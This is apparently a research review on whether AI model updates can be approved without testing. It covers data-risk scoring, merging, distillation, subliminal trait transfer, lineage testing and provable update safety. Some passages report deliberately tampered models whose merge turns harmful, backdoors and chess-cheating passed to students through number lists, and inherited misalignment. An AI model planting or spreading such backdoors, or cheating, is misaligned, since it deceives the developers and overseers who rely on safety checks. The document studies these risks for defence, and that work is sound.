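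The score separated the extremes very well. After training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 91% of requests. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, it did so for 2%, fewer than before any fine-tuning.

Filtering a realistic dataset worked less well. After training on 10,000 Dolly examples, a model gave harmful answers 79% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples reduced this only to 60%, so an approver would have had to refuse both versions. Some rows in the paper's results are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors. Small differences between the methods it compares therefore deserve little weight.

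### Scoring examples by where they move the weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models during fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. The models' weights moved steadily towards those of copies trained on harmful answers, but safety did not fall at the same pace. In one run of Qwen3-8B, most of the movement happened while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4, and the score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed.

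The researchers turned this observation into a score for each training example:

1. Train one copy of the model on 3,000 harmful answers and another to prefer safe answers. Subtract the original weights from each to get a danger direction and a safety direction.
2. Calculate how one training step on the example would change each weight matrix, and scale each change to length 1.
3. Measure how far the change points in the danger direction, subtract how far it points in the safety direction, and add up the results for all matrices.

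The scaling in the second step prevents short answers from getting high scores merely because they are short.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, ranked from riskiest to safest. With Qwen3-8B as the model and Dolly as the dataset, 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the answers were harmful, in that order. They repeated the test with earlier methods, using three models and two datasets. The table averages the six results for each method.

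| Scoring method | Riskiest group minus safest group | Cases where harm fell from each group to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Weight directions, harmful answers from BeaverTails | 55 points | 5 of 6 |
| Weight directions, harmful answers from Aegis | 44 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model that reads the text | 44 points | 1 of 6 |
| Activations at one safety-sensitive layer (LARF) | 34 points | 0 of 6 |
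| Gradient matching | 7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Representation matching | 1 point | 0 of 6 |

When the harmful answers came from Aegis, the reward model, which rates an answer's safety from its text, separated the extremes as well as the weight directions did. Examining the text of the training data can therefore be useful if it produces graded scores. The reward model was much less reliable in the middle of the range. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, its five groups led to 60%, 15%, 5%, 14% and 5% harmful answers.

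Gradient matching did far worse here than in He and colleagues' own tests, where it had to pick out only the 100 most extreme examples. Two of the models were also newer.

For the danger direction, Wang and colleagues calculated the training step from a copy of the model already fine-tuned on Alpaca or Dolly, rather than from the original. They chose the copy because its safety was especially sensitive to movement in that direction. An approver using this method would have to run a trial fine-tune first, and could then simply test the resulting model. In three of the twelve settings, the researchers passed over the most sensitive copy because, they explain, it failed to predict the damage consistently. Choosing after seeing the results makes the method look more reliable than it would be on a new dataset.

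The rankings transferred between models. The next table shows the share of harmful answers when one model scored the examples and another trained on them.

| Model that scored the data | Model that trained on them | Riskiest group | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 2.0% |

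The groups fell in the same order of harm in every case, but the amount of harm varied between models. The group rated safest using Qwen3-8B did about as much damage to Llama as the riskiest group did to Qwen3-32B. A developer could use a small model to decide which examples to remove first, but would need to set the cut-off separately for each model.

### The same data in different models

The effect of training on school maths problems depends heavily on the model. In He and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave clearly harmful answers to 41% of requests after training on 100 random problems. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples and found weakened refusals in only one of their eight models, OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Their fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of problem fulfilled at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports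 substantial damage to the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on these problems. Differences in training settings and safety tests probably explain some of the disagreement, and a check on the data would cover neither.

Chance also affects whether a fine-tune does harm. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds. Harmful compliance differed between the three runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. No score based only on the data and the starting model could have classified all of those runs correctly.

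Some traits also shift when the data contain no trace of them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on data produced without any preference for particular animals. The models' preferences still shifted, most of all for the animals they already favoured (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87). This is partly because a probability close to zero cannot fluctuate much.

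Screening examples one by one can also miss harm that arises from their combination. Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions did more damage than fine-tuning it on the 100 examples that individually looked most harmful.

### Measurements early in training

Because so much depends on the particular run, a developer may learn more from its first few training steps than from the dataset. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) proposes extracting a direction for each trait from the original model. At every saved checkpoint, the developer runs 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations at the last input token and projects the average onto each direction. Neutral prompts are better for detecting emergent misalignment than harmful requests.

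Cao and colleagues' probe gives a similar warning about refusals. Chat models add a few formatting tokens after the user's request, and the model starts computing its answer at the last of them. Fine-tuning moved harmful requests towards the harmless side at this last token, but not at the end of the request itself. Across the 138 fine-tunes, harmful compliance had risen more where less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests (rank correlation −0.87).

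In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation had already halved after 25 of the 200 training steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points of an eventual 22-point increase, so a behavioural test would also have detected the problem, though it would have needed a judge.

Each model would need its own cut-off, as with the scores for training data. A fine-tune of Gemma-3-12B kept its refusals with 42% of the original separation left, while a fine-tune of Qwen3-32B had weakened refusals with 76% left.

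## Do merged and distilled models inherit the alignment of their sources?

A merged model has two or more parent models. A distilled student has a teacher and a starting model, whose weights it starts with. An approver with good records can look up this parentage without running anything. If parentage predicted how the new model behaves, looking it up would be a very quick check.

### How a merge can lose what its parents had

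Suppose a model has three weights: one for refusing harmful requests, one for medicine and one for law. Two developers fine-tune copies of it, and both slightly weaken refusals as a side effect.

| Model | Refusal | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical fine-tune | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal fine-tune | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two fine-tunes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
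| Old model plus both weight differences | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging keeps half of each new skill. Task arithmetic adds both weight differences, (−0.3, 1, 0) and (−0.3, 0, 1), to the old model, so it keeps both skills in full but also combines the two small losses in refusal weight. If the model refuses only while its refusal weight is above 0.5, both fine-tunes and their average pass a safety test, but the task arithmetic model fails.

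Averaging can also fail when both parents compute the same function. The two-unit network used earlier, y = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x), computes the same function after its units swap places. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives each unit an incoming weight of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. For an input of 2, both parents output 6, but the averaged network outputs 0.

### The straight line between two models

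Whether averaging works depends on what lies between the parents. Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, as t goes from 0 to 1. More exactly, at every point

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(θ₁) + t·L(θ₂).

A rise above that limit is called a barrier. The two versions of the small network have a barrier between them. A model and its fine-tuned version often have none, which is one reason merging fine-tunes of the same model tends to work.

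Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether connected models also work in the same way. They trained image classifiers on pictures containing a small box whose position gave away the right answer, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without the box. One fine-tuned classifier still relied on the box, even though its 75.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures suggested it had learned to look at the objects. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% when the researchers put the box in a random place. When they swapped the picture and left the box where it was, the classifier gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

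After fine-tuning at low or moderate learning rates, such classifiers usually remained linearly connected to the originals and kept using the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must rely on different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them that reordering their units to match cannot remove. They prove this for a simplified network and support it with experiments on image classifiers.

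The converse doesn't hold. They acknowledge that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected, at least in exceptional cases. Loss also depends on the data used to measure it. A path with low loss on encyclopaedia articles could pass through models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, because the articles contain no refusals. A barrier is therefore a reason to test an update, but the absence of one is weak evidence that alignment survived. It may even mean that fine-tuning meant to remove a flaw left it in place.

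### Merging safe and unsafe models

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. To address this, the researchers generated safety examples and added them to the data that some methods use to decide how to combine the source models. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, merged the weight differences of medical and financial Llama 3 models with the weight difference from alignment training. This made the models substantially safer, with little or no loss of expertise.

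Merges of ordinary, well-behaved models have done well on simple tests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes merging every pair from a pool of five task-specific models, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. None of the merges complied with plain harmful requests, but they shared weaknesses with the original model they were all derived from. A jailbreak that works on the original may therefore work on every model derived from it.

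Merging a chat model with its own unaligned base version is riskier. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for a range of such mixtures of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the share of base weights grew, and levelled off near the base models' scores. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model. This seems likely for these models, but the safety of the two source models doesn't guarantee it, because averaging two networks can produce one that is worse than both.

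Deliberate tampering produces the worst cases. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that models can be altered so that each refuses harmful requests on its own but the merged model does not. Across nine models and four merging methods, the rate of harmful responses reached 85.4%.

In these experiments, the parents' behaviour was the best predictor of a merge's safety, but it failed when the parents had been built to deceive. None of the results identifies a structural property of the parents, such as the distance between them, that separates good merges from bad ones. The merging recipe is more informative than the parents' structure. The share of base weights predicted the rise in toxicity, and Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the weight changes made by alignment training can turn a safety-tuned model back into an unaligned one. The recipe can therefore be grounds for refusing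 a merge, but a harmless-looking recipe and safe parents aren't enough to approve one.

### What a distilled student never sees

A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs on the prompts the developer chose. Suppose a teacher refuses every harmful request, and the developer collects its answers to 800,000 questions about maths and programming. Those answers contain no refusals for the student to imitate, and training on harmless data can weaken any tendency to refuse that the student already had.

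Something like this seems to have happened with the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1's training included reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled models learned from about 800,000 samples of R1's output and had no documented safety training of their own.

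*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilling R1 into another model made that model less safe in every safety test. R1 was itself well behind OpenAI's o3-mini on safety, so its students may have copied some of its failings as well as missed some of its training. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found that attacks on the 7-billion-weight Qwen student succeeded 80% of the time on one standard benchmark and 66% on another. Further safety training helped much more when stronger models wrote the training examples than when the student wrote its own.

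Having a safety-trained teacher is therefore poor evidence that a student model is safe. The EU would have had to address this problem if it had not abandoned its concept of "safely derived models".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

It would be natural to assume that a student also misses any bad behaviour that the developer filters out of the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this is wrong. Their main experiment went as follows:

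1. Tell a language model, in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of arbitrary numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
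5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

The student came to prefer owls, although it had seen only numbers. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found that students could pick up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment successfully and extended it to politicians. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.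 It ranked a random pair correctly 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, so a content filter would have had almost nothing to find.

More serious traits, such as misalignment, also pass from teacher to student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) created teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered harmless questions on many topics, and another model removed any answer that looked misaligned. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, the teachers 83.3%, and students trained on the filtered answers 57.6%. When the teachers answered maths problems instead of general questions, the students' rate was 25.6%, even though they saw over six times as many examples.

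In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher only scores each token, so the student is never trained on text from the teacher. Misalignment still reached 67.2%.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred a backdoor from a teacher model to a student using only number lists the teacher had generated. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and training on its numbers raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

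### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small training step Δ_T that lowers L, the loss for its trait. Its outputs on number prompts then change by about JΔ_T, where J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

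Δ_S = η·JᵀJΔ_T,

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying by Δ_T gives

Δ_S·Δ_T = η·‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher took a gradient descent step on L, so a small enough student step also lowers L or, at worst, leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

For example, suppose a model's numerical output is w₁ + 2w₂, and w₁ also controls its preference for owls. The teacher's w₁ rises by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. With η = 0.2, the student's weights change by 0.2 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.02, 0.04). The student's output now matches the teacher's exactly, and its preference for owls has risen a fifth as much as the teacher's.

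In a model with a different start, the number output might be −w₁ + 2w₂. Closing the same gap of 0.1 would then move the weights by (−0.02, 0.04), and the student's preference for owls would fall slightly. Numbers carry the trait only through accidental links inside a particular model, and other models have different links. Long and Paulo (2026) found in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* that the numbers linked to an animal differ between models, even those built by the same recipe from different random seeds.

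The theorem covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied later steps in a small network with ten outputs for recognising digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to read digits. The student began with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it identified 55% of real digits, where chance is 10%.

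At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The student had therefore learned to recognise digits through a small bias repeated over many steps. A temporary penalty on drift from the starting model's outputs lowered accuracy only to 49%.

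### Disputes about when it happens

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that transfer from teacher to student peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

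Penalties that keep the weights small, or close to their old values, also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that such penalties favour simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. This counts against rules that approve updates for being small or low-rank, because the restrictions those rules encourage made the problem worse in this case.

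An approver's behavioural test can miss nearly all of an inherited preference if it leaves out the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt telling the student that it was ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 13.0% of the time with no system prompt.

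Transfer is weak or absent in some models and for some traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B, even between copies with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. For animals such as giraffes and frogs, adding the direction had no effect on the original model, and the preference didn't transfer either.

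### Ancestry as a predictor

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer of the owl preference between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that transfer can occur without one, though sharing one makes a very large difference. They used families of small Pythia models that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and by how much it typically rose in those cases.

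| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared ancestry separates cases more clearly than most of the structural properties examined so far. A mechanism also explains its effect, and a developer can check for it before training starts. The developer can then judge whether a teacher's test results apply to its student. If the two come from the same model and the teacher has a flaw, the student is likely to acquire some of it, however clean the data look. The effect can also be beneficial. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher from the same original model, the students' alignment returned almost to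 its earlier level.

Different ancestry between teacher and student is less reassuring than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When they excluded those names from training, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. Ordinary prose can also carry faint traces of a preference that any model could learn from. The table's contrast therefore applies to students trained on filtered numbers, and it comes from tests of a harmless trait in very small models.

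### Establishing who a model's parents are

All of this depends on knowing a model's true parents, and published records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some released Pythia models described as having different initial weights had the same ones, and had to train replacements. Papers also disagree about which model DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight student started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had safety training, while *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists Llama-3.1-8B, the base version. The starting model determines whether distillation destroyed the student's refusals or the student never had many.

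An approver who has both models' weights can settle such questions by comparing the weights. Two unrelated 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of random entries would have a cosine similarity of around 1/4,096 in magnitude, while a lightly fine-tuned copy would have a similarity close to 1 with its parent. The statistical fingerprints of model families give weaker evidence of the same kind. Reordering a model's units would lower the similarity, so models with a low similarity may still be related. For a distilled student, the comparison identifies the starting model but not the teacher, because the student never contained the teacher's weights.

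Without the weights, an investigator can compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving varied random prompts to the suspected child, the claimed parent and unrelated control models. If the child agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the controls, the two are probably related. Suppose the child's next token matches the parent's on 620 of 1,000 prompts. If the closest control matches on 540, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but if it matches on 610, the test is inconclusive. *Stemma* (2026) describes a similar test for models accessible only through a chat interface. It assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test.

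A confirmed lineage justifies checking the new model for its ancestors' known flaws, and it makes measurements of Δθ meaningful. It can also justify rejecting a student model whose teacher failed its safety tests. It doesn't justify approval, because DeepSeek's students and the tampered merges could all have had accurately recorded lineages.

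## Can an update be proved safe before anyone tests it?

A mathematical proof could justify approving an update, unlike a record of the models and data it came from, because a proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including inputs no tester would have tried. Researchers first explored this idea for hypothetical machines that rewrite themselves, and have since applied it to small neural networks.

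### Machines that prove their own rewrites

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. While one part of the program works on a task, another searches for a rewrite together with a proof that

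expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code alone.

When the search succeeds, the program installs the rewrite, which may even replace the part that searches for proofs.

This condition is strict because its right-hand side includes the value of waiting. A program that leaves its code alone keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that any rewrite that passes is the best one available, given the axioms and the program's resources.

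Used as an approval rule, a Gödel machine would reject many useful updates. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to reject some useful updates however long it searched, and many more if its time were limited. It would avoid approving bad updates only if its axioms were true and its utility function included everything that matters. Better automated provers would shorten the search, but nobody has axioms that accurately describe how millions of people will use a chat model.

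Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting in *Darwin Gödel Machine* but replaced the proofs with tests, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Their coding agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits this code to produce new versions of itself, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each version attempts ten programming tasks, and the most promising versions attempt up to 200. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original.

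The system keeps any new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best version's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that required an improvement at every step would have blocked its development.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the quality of the scoring test limits how far a self-improving agent can improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the performance of family lines of agents. This is also a behavioural test, so these systems share little with Schmidhuber's approval rule except the name.

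*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) also uses proofs, but for changes to ordinary software. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to a running interpreter (a program that runs other programs). The proposer must attach a proof that every program that already worked will give the same result, and a small trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof is valid. In Amin's demonstration, the checker accepted a change that let a number act as a multiplication instruction, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24 while "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because that change had no valid proof.

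With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the proposer. But the condition suits additions that leave existing behaviour alone. A fine-tune would fail the condition because it changes many of the model's existing output probabilities.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A proof about a more capable successor raises a further problem, because an agent that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, such as "whatever it does will be safe". Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls such reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

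Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to set this up runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule in S. The agent can infer that the successor will have a proof in S that each of its actions is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must infer "the action is safe" from "S proves that the action is safe".

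Löb's theorem blocks that step. According to the theorem, if S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true", then S can already prove P. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could have proved the same thing directly, which requires knowing the action in advance. The agent also can't add a rule that everything S proves is true. If S could prove that rule about itself, the rule would apply to 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem S could then prove that 0 = 1.

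One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system that S can prove to be sound. The successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes a design that allows an endless chain of trust, but an agent with this design can put off its goal forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button once can reason each day that tomorrow's version will press it, and so never press it.

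Other designs avoid both problems but have weaknesses of their own, which the workshop notes describe. For example, an agent might prove a difficult theorem, write it in a notebook and read it a week later. Under most of the designs, the agent couldn't conclude from the note that the theorem is true, because that would mean trusting its own proof system.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that weigh probabilities instead of proving theorems, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them. They first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan of responses at once, and assume that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, the agent then has an equally good plan in which it behaves as its modified self would have, without modifying itself. It therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

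The three researchers find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a successor it cannot predict. Their next theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time, but it assumes that the agent's decisions are already well coordinated. They describe the work as preliminary. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, which could include harmful goals.

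None of this stops a company from proving things about its chat models, because its engineers do not have to reason in the same formal system as the model, and the model does not choose its words by proving theorems. The obstacle would matter more if AI systems that relied on proofs began to approve their own successors. Engineers can also pursue the more modest goal of proving that every model in some region of weight space meets a written standard.

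### A region of weights in which every model passes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. As before, φ is a score for a model's failures, where lower is better, and δ is the highest acceptable average. A connected region T of weight space is a locally invariant domain if it contains the old weights θ and if

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where the average is over inputs x and correct answers y from a stated distribution. The region that contains only the old model qualifies, provided that model meets the standard, but it allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for a large region, and make the search manageable by considering only boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

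For example, suppose a model with two weights computes f(x) = wx + b, with w = 2 and b = −1, and f(x) must stay positive for every x from 1 to 2. In the box where w is between 1.5 and 2.5 and b is between −1.4 and −0.6, the lowest value of wx is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the lowest value of b is −1.4, so f(x) is never below 0.1. This calculation covers infinitely many models and inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

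Suppose a fine-tune would set w = 1.2 and b = −1.3. That model would fail, because f(1) = −0.1. Projecting the update into the box means moving each weight to the nearest permitted value, so w becomes 1.5, b stays the same and f(1) rises to 0.2. Another fine-tune might set w = 2.8 and b = −1.2. This update is also outside the box, although f(x) would never fall below 1.6. Refusing it would be needless, and projecting it would reduce w to 2.5 for no benefit.

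Once a developer has calculated the box, an approver can check an update from the weight file alone by comparing each weight with two stored numbers. The check doesn't depend on the training method or the data, even if an attacker chose the data. Safe LoRA and similar methods also project updates, but without a proof that the result is safe.

For a real network, the developer has to find out what outputs the models in a box of weights can produce. The paper uses interval bound propagation, which passes a range through each layer instead of a single number. For each example, this gives the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that example right. The calculation takes at most four times the computation of running the model normally.

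A search then widens the box, with a penalty that grows when the worst-case failure rate exceeds δ. The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. In one experiment, the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task appeared early in the search. Later, the search mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output and kept the decisive weights almost fixed.

The developer also has only a limited number of examples, N, from the distribution of inputs. To allow for this, the paper adds a safety margin. If the score is between 0 and 1, the worst-case failure rate measured on the examples must be no higher than

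δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 10%, the developer therefore needs a measured worst case of at most 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

This formula requires far more examples than necessary when failures are rare. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% would take about 1.5 million examples with no failures, whereas an exact calculation for pass-or-fail scores would need about 3,000. The examples must also have played no part in choosing the box. The paper specifies held-out examples, but an algorithm in its appendix runs the search on the model's training data, so an approver should ask for a final check on fresh examples.

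Later updates may have to preserve what earlier ones taught. Suppose the small model must now also keep f(3) at or below 7, and the developer certifies a second box with w between 1.8 and 2.6 and b between −1.2 and −0.8. The models guaranteed to meet both requirements are those in the overlap, where w is between 1.8 and 2.5 and b is between −1.2 and −0.8. The overlap has about a third of the first box's area. Each new requirement can only shrink it, unless the developer keeps some of the old data and calculates a new box around the current weights.

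### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network, with two convolutional layers and one final layer, on one pair after another. Every continual-learning method in the comparison kept its accuracy on the earlier pairs when the network was given the pair a digit came from. Without that information, the network had to classify each digit among all those seen so far, and average accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew. The new method was competitive with the others and guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the earlier digits.

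The guarantee could leave a network little room to learn. In the harder version, a network confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 39% when the researchers fixed the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair before calculating the box. It rose to 73% when they used some data from the second pair to decide which weights should stay free to change, and fixed the other 82.5%. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that a developer who knows roughly what an update will teach the network can get a much more useful guarantee. Training on two pairs with the guarantee took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

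The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The researchers trained all of ResNet18, an image classifier, on the first task and then updated only its final layer. (The appendix instead describes a small classifier on top of the frozen network.) In the version where the network had to tell animals from other things, the method was more accurate than its rivals, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than what the rivals achieved without a guarantee.

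The experiments closest to language models tested hate speech classifiers. Commercial and open models turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a single linear layer classified it as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, calculated a certified box for it, then updated it on five other datasets while keeping it inside the box. This constraint sometimes made the layer slightly less accurate on the new data than an unconstrained update did, but it guaranteed a meaningful minimum accuracy on the original data. A similar experiment, which extended an English sentiment classifier to other languages, also gave useful guarantees.

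The language models stayed frozen and only a classifier that chose between two or three labels could change, so these results do not certify a whole chat model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the method works in principle for models of any size, and suggest it could support the FDA's pre-approved changes to medical devices. That seems realistic for a small classifier inside such a device.

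### Why the guarantees weaken with depth

Even for a single layer, the method can overestimate how many failures one model could make, because it picks the worst-case weights separately for each example. If one model in the box fails on the first example and another fails on the second, the method counts both failures, even though there may be no single model that fails on both.

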